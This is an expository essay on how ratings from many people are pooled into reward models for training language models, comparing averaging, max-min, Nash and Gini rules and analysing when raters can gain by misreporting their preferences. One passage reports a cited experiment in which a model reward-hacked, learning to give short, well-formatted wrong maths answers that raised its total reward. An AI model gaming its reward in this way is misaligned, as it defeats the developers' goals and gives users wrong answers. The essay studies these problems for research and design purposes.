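Gita's lie works because a blank ballot can never count as a win. Elkind and colleagues show that a max-min rule can pass the test if every voter approves at least one option on every issue. The rule must also use what they call lexicographic tie-breaking, which picks the best max-min outcome for voter 1, breaks any remaining ties in favour of voter 2, and so on.

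The panel from the opening example meets these conditions if Anna comes first in the order, Boris second and Chen third. At least two of them always agree about citations, so the rule can satisfy those two on citations and the third on tone. An honest Boris is therefore sure of at least one win, whatever the others report. If he pretends to oppose citations, his only recorded win may be an answer without citations, which he doesn't want. This happens when Chen also opposes them. The lie therefore lowers Boris's worst case from one win to none, while his best case remains two wins.

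A panel can get this protection by requiring an answer on every issue or by counting a blank as approval of all the options. Elkind and colleagues find the second approach more reasonable when, for example, someone in a group of friends has no opinion about where to eat. Neither measure would stop Boris if he had seen the other ballots. With Anna first in the order, honest ballots still lead to a formal tone, and his lie still gets him a friendly one.

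## How ratings on several attributes become one reward model

Boris had to know his panel's pooling rule to plan his lie. A panel that rates AI answers also has a pooling rule, but developers spread it over several data-processing steps and may not think of it as a voting rule.

### One answer and its raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe such a pipeline in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and had a language model without safety filters answer them. One prompt asks why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model's answer accepts the insult and blames upbringing and poor schooling. Raters read each prompt and answer, then rated the answer on five attributes, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree": toxicity,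 emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness.

The 1,095 raters, from the United States and Germany, judged five answers each and gave 27,375 ratings in all. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and the group changed from answer to answer. For each attribute, raters disagreed on about 85 per cent of the answers. The attributes could also conflict, since raters found about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware to be toxic as well.

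Suppose three raters give the answer about Australian women a 2, a 4 and a 4 for toxicity. Ali and colleagues compared five ways to turn such ratings into training data. The last column of the table shows the average drop in toxicity scores across seven language models after training on the resulting data.

| Method | What remains of 2, 4, 4 | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 2, 4, 4 | 0.242 |
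| Average, then round | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 2 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | Nothing | 0.039 |

Unanimity probably did badly because it threw away most of the data. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging worked much better than taking the first rater, and both leave one label per answer. The figures measure how much toxic output the training removed, not how well each method served the raters who disagreed.

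These experiments mostly used Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It doesn't need a separate reward model, but the developer still has to combine the ratings across raters and attributes before training starts.

### Weighing the attributes

The simplest way to do both is to average each attribute over the raters and take a weighted sum. Write $r_{v,i}(x,y)$ for the score that rater $v$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on attribute $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight the developer chooses for that attribute. With $n$ raters and $k$ attributes, the reward is

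$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v=1}^{n} r_{v,i}(x,y) \right)$$

A reward model then learns to predict this number for new answers, or developers train one model per attribute and add up the predictions. Averaging the raters' scores on each attribute first gives the same reward as computing each rater's weighted total and averaging those totals, so this method is the utilitarian rule with graded scores in place of approvals.

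*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly use fixed weights when training language models on several rewards. The weighted sum does not show which attributes produced it. With equal weights, a correct but badly formatted answer can earn as much as a well-formatted wrong one. In one of the paper's runs, a model trained on maths problems got separate rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earned the format and length rewards.

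Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. For each attribute they compute a priority $U_i$, which is high when its score is lagging behind the others, fluctuating or failing to improve. The new weight is

$$w_i = k \, \frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

With this method, one model averaged 60.7 per cent accuracy on three maths tests, compared with 37.5 per cent under fixed equal weights. Its format score fell from 94.4 to 70.2, which most people would accept in exchange for correct answers. The method gives extra weight to attributes that are behind, as fair voting rules do for voters. An attribute's weight then depends on the scores of all the others, so a report on one attribute can affect the weight of another.

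Attributes can compete even when nobody assigns them explicit weights. When Ali and colleagues merged the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings into one training set, toxicity fell by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when they trained on the toxicity ratings alone. Emotional awareness improved about as much with the merged set as with its own ratings alone.

The stage at which developers combine the attributes also affects behaviour. Instead of adding up the rewards, they can first estimate, for each attribute, how much better than expected an action turned out, and then combine those estimates. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on simulated humanoid robots whose users can adjust attributes such as energy use or arm swing. In one simulator, adding up the rewards made the robot respond about twice as strongly when a user raised an attribute's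 weight, but it also more than doubled the unintended changes in the other attributes. In a second simulator the differences were much smaller. A weight of 0.3 in the formula therefore doesn't guarantee any particular influence on behaviour.

### Leaving the weighing to the raters

Developers can avoid choosing weights by asking only which of two answers is better overall. HelpSteer2, a dataset from 2024, had separate five-point scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Steerable Pluralism*). For its successor, from the chip company NVIDIA, raters give a single score from −3, if the first answer is much better, to 3, if the second is (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The guidelines still mention particular attributes. Raters of computer code, for example, have to consider whether it has enough comments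 and follows an established style. But each rater decides how much weight to give these attributes relative to everything else.

Three to five people compare each pair of answers. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most, drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise round their average. Negative scores favor the first answer. If five raters give −2, −1, −1, 1 and 3, the researchers discard the scores of the two people who preferred the second answer and record −1, meaning that the first answer is slightly better.

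The full dataset has over 40,000 pairs from more than 6,400 raters. Wang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the English part of it and used that model to train a version of Meta's Llama. After training, the Llama model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test with 500 difficult user requests, up from 62.4.

In its basic form, fitting one model to everyone's comparisons means choosing the reward function $R$ that minimises

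$$-\sum_{v} \; \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D_v} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))}}$$

where $D_v$ contains rater $v$'s comparisons, $y^+$ is the answer they chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

One might expect the fitted model to be the average of the raters' own reward functions, but it isn't. If a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favours answer 1, the best-fitting lead for answer 1 is

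$$R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose Anna's reward function puts answer 1 ahead by 4, while Boris's and Chen's each put answer 2 ahead by 1.5. If they label according to the Bradley-Terry model, Anna chooses answer 1 about 98 per cent of the time and the other two about 18 per cent each. If all three give the same number of labels, answer 1 gets 45 per cent of the total, so the pooled model puts answer 2 ahead by 0.2. Averaging the three reward functions would put answer 1 ahead by 0.33. Anna can at most choose answer 1 every time, so most of the strength of her preference is lost.

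### One reward model per rater

If developers keep the raters' data apart, they can fit a separate reward model $R_v$ for each rater and decide later how to combine them. Write $J_v(\pi)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $R_v$. Kleine Buening and colleagues start from such individual reward functions and aim for the policy with the highest average,

$$\max_\pi \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v} J_v(\pi)$$

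MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, aims instead to do as well as possible for the worst-off rater or group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_v J_v(\pi)$$

Nash welfare multiplies the raters' gains over a fallback level $d_v$, such as the reward of the policy before training:

$$\max_\pi \; \prod_v \big( J_v(\pi) - d_v \big)$$

A generalized Gini sum sorts the rewards from lowest to highest, $J_{(1)} \le \dots \le J_{(n)}$, and gives the lower ones at least as much weight as the higher ones:

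$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j J_{(j)}(\pi), \qquad \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_n$$

The table compares three policies, using made-up rewards for Anna, Boris and Chen. The fallback level is zero, and the Gini weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each half the one before.

| | Anna | Boris | Chen | Average | Minimum | Product | Gini sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | **6.33** | 1 | 80 | 4.29 |
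| Policy 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.00 | 4 | **196** | **5.29** |
| Policy 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | **5** | 125 | 5.00 |

Policy 1 has the highest average, although Chen gets almost nothing from it. The max-min policy raises Chen from 4 to 5 but causes large losses for Anna and Boris. Nash welfare and the Gini sum are highest for the policy in between.

A generalized Gini sum is an OWA rule with rewards in place of numbers of wins, so it includes the average and max-min as special cases. Nash welfare, the product of the raters' rewards, is closer to a Thiele rule. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the sum of the rewards' logarithms, so each further unit of reward counts for less the more a rater already has. PAV's total for a voter with $s$ wins, $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/s$, grows in nearly the same way. The rules that voters can exploit by free-riding therefore have direct counterparts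 in training, although whether the same lies work there depends on what raters can report. Unlike an issue, which is either won or lost, a reward can be any size.

Few raters supply enough data to train a model of their own, so developers have to group people. In Ali and colleagues' study, each person gave only five answers, far too few for an individual model. Ali and colleagues instead trained separate policies on the ratings of men and women, liberals and conservatives, and Black and white participants. The policies trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than those trained on men's.

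### What LEMUR compares

The most direct comparison of these designs comes from robot control. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots on the comparisons of several "teachers", which were mostly computer programs with fixed preferences. One teacher might want a running robot to go fast, and another might want it to save energy. Their method, LEMUR, fits one reward model per teacher and maximises

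$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{w}^{\top} \hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}(s_t,a_t)$ lists the reward that each teacher's model gives for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ add up to 1, and $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. LEMUR trains six policies with different weights and lets each user pick the one they like best. This postpones the compromise that a panel sharing one assistant would have to make.

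Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with PbMORL, which fits one reward model to all the teachers' labels, and with FPbRL, which learns a reward for each teacher and combines the rewards in a Gini sum. The table gives each result's hypervolume, which rises when a set of policies performs better or covers a wider range of trade-offs.

| Task | LEMUR | PbMORL (one pooled model) | FPbRL (Gini sum) |
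|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (thousands) | 11.0 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| Hopping robot (millions) | 3.67 | 2.27 | 0.07 |
| Running robot (millions) | 48.6 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Closing a drawer (millions) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

On the drawer task, results varied so much between runs that the differences mean little. LEMUR clearly beat the pooled model only with the hopping robot, where its learned rewards also matched the teachers' true preferences better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 against the pooled model's 0.51.

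The low figures for FPbRL aren't good evidence against fairness objectives. It produces one policy rather than six, which limits its hypervolume, and on three of the tasks it used a training algorithm that learns more slowly. A better test is to replace the weighted sum in LEMUR with a Gini sum and change nothing else. When Adikari and colleagues did this with the running robot, the two versions performed about equally well. But the two teachers in that test didn't disagree much. One put 60 per cent of its weight on the first of two objectives and 40 per cent on the second, and the other did the reverse.

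For the running robot, LEMUR's best compromise had a Gini sum of 4,886 and PbMORL's had 3,313, with a weight of 2/3 on the less satisfied teacher. Separate reward models may not explain the difference, because on this task the pooled model matched the teachers' preferences about as well as LEMUR's models did, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.71 respectively.

Two simpler methods, which trained a single policy on either a pooled reward model or the average of the separate models, hardly learned anything. Adikari and colleagues conclude that merging conflicting rewards into one number degrades performance. That explanation is doubtful for the averaged rewards, because LEMUR's own policies also maximise a weighted sum of the teachers' rewards, and those with intermediate weights pursue almost the same goal as the average. Each of these policies also has the experience of the five others,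 which LEMUR stores in a shared memory. Removing that memory reduced LEMUR's performance more than any other change in the researchers' component tests.

### Where each rater's scale begins

Max-min and the Gini sum depend on how well off one rater is compared with another, and comparisons between answers don't contain this information. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a rater's rewards doesn't change any predicted choice.

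Chen's rewards in the table of three policies would fit Chen's comparisons equally well if 10 were added to each. Chen would then have 11, 14 and 15 and look like the best-off member under every policy. Max-min and the Gini sum would both switch to policy 1, the one Chen likes least. The average favours policy 1 with or without the added 10, which raises every policy's average by the same amount. Nash welfare would still choose policy 2, because Chen's fallback level would also rise by 10, leaving Chen's gains over it unchanged. Stretching Chen's scale wouldn't change the Nash choice either, since it would multiply every policy's product of gains by the same number.

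Developers who use max-min or a Gini sum therefore have to set a zero point by convention. They might give each rater's average reward over a fixed set of answers the value zero, or do the same with the reward of the untrained policy. Adikari and colleagues, when they report how LEMUR copes with stronger disagreement, set a random policy to 0 and a policy trained on the teacher's true preferences to 1:

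$$\tilde{R} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ideal}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Conventions of this kind fix the size of a unit as well as the zero point. Suppose the panel scores each member's worst policy 0 and their best 1. Policy 2 is then worth 0.4 to Anna, 0.67 to Boris and 0.75 to Chen, while each of the other two policies is worth 0 to at least one member. Max-min now chooses policy 2, although it chose policy 3 with the original numbers, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer either choice.

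People may use the same rating scale differently, so their ratings may not be comparable. In Ali and colleagues' data, men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. The men may have been less bothered by the responses or just more reluctant to tick "strongly agree", and applying a max-min rule would require knowing which.

With a single pooled reward, the zero point rarely matters. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average, so any constant added to all the scores cancels out. A max-min rule takes the minimum over raters before that subtraction, so the constant in each rater's scores affects who counts as worst off.

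### A fixed budget for every rater

Developers may also rescale the raters' scores so that nobody gains influence merely by using the ends of the scale. Suppose rater $v$'s reward is a weighted sum of attributes with weights $\theta_{v,i}$. One way to normalise it is to divide each weight by the total:

$$\tilde{\theta}_{v,i} = \frac{\theta_{v,i}}{\sum_j |\theta_{v,j}|}$$

Every rater then has the same budget of 1 to spread over the attributes. If Boris cares equally about citations and a friendly tone, each gets 0.5. If he reports no interest in citations, tone gets the whole budget, so his influence on tone doubles although he has said nothing new about it. The budget is one of the shared limits from the opening section, and it links the attributes even if the developer then takes a plain average over the raters. LEMUR's simulated teachers have such budgets too, since each teacher's weights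 on the robot's objectives add up to 1.

Dividing a rater's scores by their standard deviation has a similar effect, except that the budget applies to the squares of the weights. Boris's weight on tone would then rise from 0.71 to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume only an upper limit on the sum of squares. This limit forces a trade-off only on raters who reach it, so others can raise one weight without lowering another.

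The link between attributes disappears if developers normalise each attribute separately, for example by rescaling Boris's tone scores using only his other tone scores. He then can't give up influence over citations to gain influence over tone, or the reverse. But the rescaled scores also no longer reflect any honest difference in how much he cares about the two.

### Which designs are in use

Developers are known to make wide use of only the two designs that look utilitarian, fixed attribute weights and a single pooled reward model. Wang and colleagues describe RLHF as an important part of training the open models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, and RLHF typically uses one reward model for everyone. Developers publish much less about how they merge raters' scores, and NVIDIA's account of its filtering and averaging is unusually complete. Max-min, Nash and Gini objectives are documented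 only in research, much of it on simulated tasks.

Public input has also reached a deployed system through written rules rather than a reward model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people about how OpenAI's models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the models' intended behaviour, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. Its staff decided which changes to adopt.

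Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned input from about 1,000 people in 19 countries into a numerical score. Participants rated criteria for a good answer, such as citing real studies, from −10 to 10, and could add criteria of their own. An answer's score is

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{c \,\in\, C(y)} \bar{r}_c \, \sqrt[4]{n_c}$$

where $C(y)$ is the set of criteria the answer meets, $\bar{r}_c$ is the average rating of criterion $c$, $n_c$ is the number of people who rated it and $S_{\max}$ is the highest score any answer could get. OpenAI presents the score as a diagnostic tool, not as a reward for training. When new answers were put to the test, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time.

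Taking the fourth root of the number of raters gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. A criterion rated only by the person who added it, at 10, contributes 10 × 1 = 10 points. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average also contributes 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2 and 5 × 2 = 10.

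## Whether free-riding works on a pooled reward model

Free-riding can work on a reward model only if three conditions hold:

- The rater cares how the trained system will behave.
- The panel settles some attribute the way the rater wants, even without the rater's support.
- The pooling rule rewards the rater for seeming to lose on that attribute. It either gives more influence to raters who seem worse off or frees part of a fixed budget for other attributes.

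Whether raters care and whether an attribute is safe depend mostly on the panel, but the link between attributes depends on the pipeline, and several designs lack it. If developers average the ratings for each attribute and add the averages with fixed weights, a false rating for accuracy changes only the accuracy score. In LEMUR, the robot-training method with one reward model per teacher, a teacher who seems badly served gets no extra weight, because Adikari and colleagues don't use the teachers' feedback to learn the weights that trade one teacher off against another.

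Yuan and colleagues' method links the attributes by changing their weights during training, but it helps attributes that lag behind, regardless of who rated them. A rater who wanted friendlier answers would therefore gain more by rating every answer low on friendliness than by opposing citations.

### Hiding a preference under max-min training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the training method closest to the rule that Boris exploited. The method first sorts raters into groups by repeatedly fitting one reward model per group and then moving each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's labels. During training, it repeatedly identifies the group that is worst off under the current policy and updates the policy in that group's favour.

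Max-min training addresses a weakness of pooled training. When one simulated group had ten times as many users as another, a single reward model predicted 72 per cent of the larger group's choices but only 42 per cent of the smaller group's. In another test, 80 per cent of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20 per cent for short ones. Pooled training made the reviews positive but did not shorten them, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

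Kleine Buening and colleagues show that training on a pooled reward model isn't strategyproof, meaning that a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In their example, a rater opposes an attribute they don't care about and that attribute loses, which isn't free-riding. A constructed example with two raters shows how free-riding could work.

Suppose a model's answers are either accurate ($z_1 = 1$) or not ($z_1 = 0$), and their level of detail $z_2$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Both raters want accuracy, but rater 1 wants detail and rater 2 wants brevity:

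$$u_1 = z_1 + z_2, \qquad u_2 = z_1 + 1 - z_2$$

With honest reports, max-min pooling chooses accurate answers with a detail level of 1/2, which are worth 1.5 to each rater. Now suppose rater 1 understates the value of accuracy and reports $w z_1 + z_2$, with $w$ somewhere between 0 and 1. The rule still chooses accurate answers, and it sets the detail so that the two reported rewards are equal:

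$$w + z_2 = 2 - z_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_2 = 1 - \frac{w}{2}$$

Rater 1's true value is then $2 - w/2$, and rater 2's is $1 + w/2$. If rater 1 claims not to care about accuracy at all ($w = 0$), rater 1 gets 2 and rater 2 gets 1. The total is 3 whatever rater 1 reports, so rater 2 loses whatever rater 1 gains.

Setting $w$ to 0 is like leaving citations off an approval ballot. That is enough to count as free-riding under Lackner and colleagues' definition, so Rater 1 doesn't have to claim to prefer wrong answers.

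Nash welfare with a fallback level of zero would choose the same level of detail as the max-min rule here, and so would any Gini sum that gives the less satisfied rater more weight. If the rewards are summed instead, the two reports add up to $(1 + w) z_1 + 1$. Detail cancels out of this sum, so understating accuracy has no effect on detail.

Developers can also protect badly served raters by setting a floor on each rater's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare subject to such a floor, and prove that this amounts to giving extra weight to exactly the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, suppose the floor is 1. If both raters are honest, every accurate answer meets the floor for both, whatever its level of detail, so a tie-break has to settle the detail. If rater 1 hides the wish for accuracy, only answers with full detail meet the floor for rater 1,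 so the rule has to choose one of those.

### When both raters hide the same preference

Rater 2 can misreport in the same way. If both raters report no interest in accuracy, the rule again sets the detail to 1/2, but neither report now supports accuracy. The table gives the true values for rater 1 and rater 2, in that order.

| | Rater 2 is honest | Rater 2 hides accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 is honest | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 2 |
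| Rater 1 hides accuracy | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 1.5 if the model stays accurate, 0.5 and 0.5 if it doesn't |

Accuracy then depends on the starting model rather than on the reports. MaxMin-RLHF, like most RLHF, penalizes moving away from that model, so the trained model would probably stay about as accurate. If the starting model was accurate, neither rater loses anything from the two lies; otherwise, both end up with a third of what they would have gotten by reporting honestly.

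In the bad case, as with Boris and Chen, lying benefits rater 1 on average only if rater 2 is less than 50% likely to lie too.

Two careful raters who misreport might each leave a little weight on accuracy, because the rule keeps accuracy as long as the two weights add up to more than zero. But a reward model only estimates these weights from a limited number of labels. If the raters aim for 0.05 each and the estimates come out as −0.1 and 0.05, the rule drops accuracy even though both raters wanted it.

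Rater 1 can also exaggerate too much, even if no one else misreports. Reporting a negative weight, which means claiming to prefer wrong answers, gains nothing, since $w = 0$ already brings full detail. If $w$ is below −0.5, any accurate answer gives rater 1 less than 0.5, judged by the reports. An inaccurate answer with a detail level of 1/2 appears to give both raters 0.5, so the max-min rule drops accuracy. Rater 1 then actually gets 0.5, compared with 1.5 for an honest report.

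That danger depends on where each rater's scale begins. Free-riding is considerably safer if the developers shift every report so that its lowest possible value is 0. Accurate answers with full detail then give both raters a reported reward of 1, however strongly rater 1 opposes accuracy. No inaccurate answer can beat that, because it would give rater 2 at most 1. When $w \le -1$, an inaccurate answer with no detail ties with the accurate, fully detailed one, so rater 1 loses only if the tie is broken against them.

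Other choices of zero make it less profitable. Suppose the developers give each rater's average reward over a fixed set of answers the value 0. In that set, a share $m$ of the answers is accurate and the average detail is 1/2. Max-min pooling then chooses accurate answers with

$$z_2 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-w)(1-m)}{2}$$

If none of the answers in the set is accurate, the result is the same as before. If half are accurate, hiding a preference for accuracy raises the detail only to 0.75. If all are accurate, the lie achieves nothing, because accuracy no longer counts as a gain for anyone. A free-rider can therefore exploit an attribute everyone agrees about only to the extent that it improves on the zero point. Max-min training offers few such opportunities if the developers measure rewards from a model that already does well on those attributes.

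If every report is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, hiding accuracy raises the level of detail only to 2/3 instead of 1. Rater 1's opinion on detail then fills the whole scale, which makes rater 1 look better off and reduces the compensation.

### Free-riding on a fixed budget

When developers add up the raters' rewards, the same stretching helps the free-rider. In a second constructed example, three raters each report one weight for accuracy and one for detail. The developers scale each rater's pair of weights to length 1, so that their squares add up to 1, and then sum the weights for each attribute. If the sum is positive, the trained model has as much of that attribute as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse a setting in which the sign determines the outcome in this way, but they take the median of the weights instead of the sum.

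| | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Rater 2 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Rater 3 | 0.96 | −0.28 |
| Sum of honest reports | 2.56 | −0.28 |
| Sum if rater 1 reports 0 and 1 | 1.76 | 0.12 |

Rater 1 hides the wish for accuracy and gets answers that are both detailed and accurate. Only the normalisation links the two attributes, since a plain sum doesn't give a rater more influence on one attribute to make up for an apparent loss on the other. A less conspicuous lie also works. If rater 1 reports weights of 0.28 for accuracy and 0.96 for detail, the report still supports accuracy, and the weights for detail sum to 0.08. With the median, the pooled weight for detail would have stayed at −0.28 however high a weight rater 1 reported.

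Rater 2 could respond by putting all their weight on brevity, reporting 0 for accuracy and −1 for detail. The sum for detail would return to −0.28, but the sum for accuracy would fall to 0.96, all of it from rater 3. If rater 3 then did the same, the pooled reward would give accuracy no weight, although all three raters care more about accuracy than about detail.

### One reward model for everyone

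The most common design pools everyone's comparisons of whole answers and, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, drops the raters' identities, so it can't compensate anyone for past losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out free-riding here. In their model, pooled training has the same effect on everyone's expected welfare as drawing a rater at random for each query and following that rater's choice, so a false label on one query can't bring any benefit on another.

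The result assumes that the deployed model chooses between the same pairs of answers that the raters compared. But developers usually train the policy to write new answers, which can combine qualities that no rater saw together. Raters may then have to decide which quality to support with a label, because they can make only one choice between two answers that differ in several ways.

Here is a constructed example. Ten raters compare two pairs of answers:

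- Pair 1 has a cited, friendly answer and an uncited, formal one.
- Pair 2 has a cited, formal answer and an uncited, friendly one.

One rater always chooses the formal answer and one always chooses the friendly answer. The other eight, including Boris, care more about citations than tone, so they choose the cited answer each time. In both pairs, the cited answer gets nine votes out of ten. Suppose the reward model adds $a$ for citations and $b$ for a friendly tone. The best fit satisfies

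$$a + b = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1}, \qquad a - b = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1}$$

so $a$ is about 2.20 and $b$ is 0. Citations earn a clear reward and neither tone has an advantage.

If Boris falsely picks the uncited, friendly answer in pair 2, the cited answer's share falls to 80 per cent, which makes $a$ about 1.79 and $b$ about 0.41. A policy that only maximised this reward would write cited, friendly answers, so the lie has worked. An observer couldn't tell from the label whether Boris was hiding his interest in citations or exaggerating his interest in tone. The two can be separated if raters compare answers that differ only in tone, since they can then express a view on tone without giving up anything on citations.

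Boris still loses something, because the reward for citations has fallen. A smaller winning margin doesn't change the result of a vote, but in training it can change how often the model does something. The size of this effect depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because training multiplies the starting odds of an answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward. The table assumes that the starting model cites sources half the time and, independently, is friendly half the time.

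| | Cited, honest labels | Cited, after the lie | Friendly, honest labels | Friendly, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 90% | 86% | 50% | 60% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 98.8% | 97.3% | 50% | 69% |

With the stronger penalty, Boris gains from the lie only if he cares less than about 2.3 times as much about citations as about tone. With the weaker penalty, he gains as long as that ratio is below about 13. As training optimizes more strongly for the highest reward, it becomes more like a vote and free-riding becomes safer.

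### Why most raters are unlike voters

Free-riding is therefore possible even in the common design, but most raters have little chance to gain from it. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare raters with voters. Voters typically rank every candidate on a fixed list, whereas raters see only a few of endlessly many possible answers, and their ratings produce a scoring rule that must also work for answers nobody has rated. Dai and Fleisig conclude that strategyproofness is "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a score.

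Having many possible answers isn't much protection against misreporting by itself. A rater who always marks cited answers down doesn't need to see every one, because a reward model is supposed to extend the pattern to new answers. The number of raters matters more. Community Alignment, one of the datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, has 2,387 raters. If a panel of that size were divided as in the ten-rater example, with $\beta = 1$, Boris's lie would raise the share of friendly answers only from 50 to about 50.06 per cent, so he would have little reason to lie.

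Compensation can undo this dilution. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied welfare floors to their data, the cost to average welfare came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. Nobody in that study was lying, but a rater who passed for one of those people would have far more influence than an ordinary rater in a pool of 2,387. MaxMin-RLHF restores some of the dilution by grouping raters. Its larger experiments had thirty simulated training users in each group, so a lone liar would barely change the group's reward model and might end up in a different group.

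A free-rider also has to know that an attribute is safe, and individual raters are hard to predict. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that the reliability of a single rater's scores in the HelpSteer2 dataset, measured against the other raters' scores, is 0.63 for correctness, 0.44 for verbosity and 0.26 for coherence. However, averages over a large panel are easier to predict, and a free-rider can easily guess that most people want correct answers.

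The pooling rule is harder to guess. Developers rarely publish it, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that production models probably combine several reward models and training objectives. Experimental evidence suggests that secrecy can hamper manipulation. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which Björkegren and colleagues paid people if a phone app classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though with a lot of variation. Those who didn't see it often failed to do so. A rater who had to guess how a false label on citations affects tone would have a harder task than either group.

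Even a rater who knew the rule would have to predict how the reward model generalises between attributes. If accurate answers in the training data also tend to be detailed, the model can fail to separate the two qualities. Rater 1, who wants detail, might then lower the model's scores for detailed answers by marking accurate answers down. If accurate answers tended to be less detailed, the same misreporting would raise the scores for detailed answers more than Rater 1 planned. Neither effect can occur in an election with a separate ballot for each issue.

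Finally, many raters have no reason to try. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they are typically crowdsourced workers, who may never use the model they help to train. Some raters do care about the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions labellers with ideological motives. Companies also ask their users to choose between two responses, and these users have a stake in how the model behaves, but each contributes a tiny part of the data.

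### Panels that resemble an electorate

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the designers' own standards to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about public opinion, or exercise authority on behalf of the population. In the first role, the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the authority role, a representative panel acts as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with them. Free-riding is most plausible in this role, because the panel's members are supposed to represent what people want and their reports carry weight.

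Coyne also mentions that outvoted members might accept majority rule because votes on other issues give them further chances to be in the majority. A panel that wanted to guarantee that they sometimes win would give extra influence to members who keep losing, which is what a free-rider needs. Coyne mainly recommends splitting rating tasks into separable dimensions and choosing a suitable procedure for each. This split would also prevent free-riding if no dimension's result depended on reports about the others.

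The public-input exercises at OpenAI described earlier gave participants a stake but no way to gain influence on some values by misreporting their views on others. CoVal's score, for example, averages the ratings of each criterion separately.

A small panel of experts comes closer to Boris's situation. Its members may know each other's views, rate many of the same answers and use the resulting system in their own work. Each label also counts for more, so a lie can gain more on one attribute but lose more on another, and hardly any attribute is safe if a member stops supporting it. Suppose the panel in the comparison example had five members: one devoted to each of the two tones, and three, including Boris, who cared most about citations. With $\beta = 1$, his lie would raise the share of friendly answers from 50 to 62 per cent but lower the share of cited ones from 80 to 71 per cent.

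An organised campaign with many members on a large panel can reduce this problem by telling some of them to hide a shared preference and the rest to keep supporting it, much as parties direct their supporters' votes under the single transferable vote. Its members are then less likely to defeat an option they all want. Under MaxMin-RLHF, a campaign large enough to form its own group could act like rater 1 in the two-rater example.

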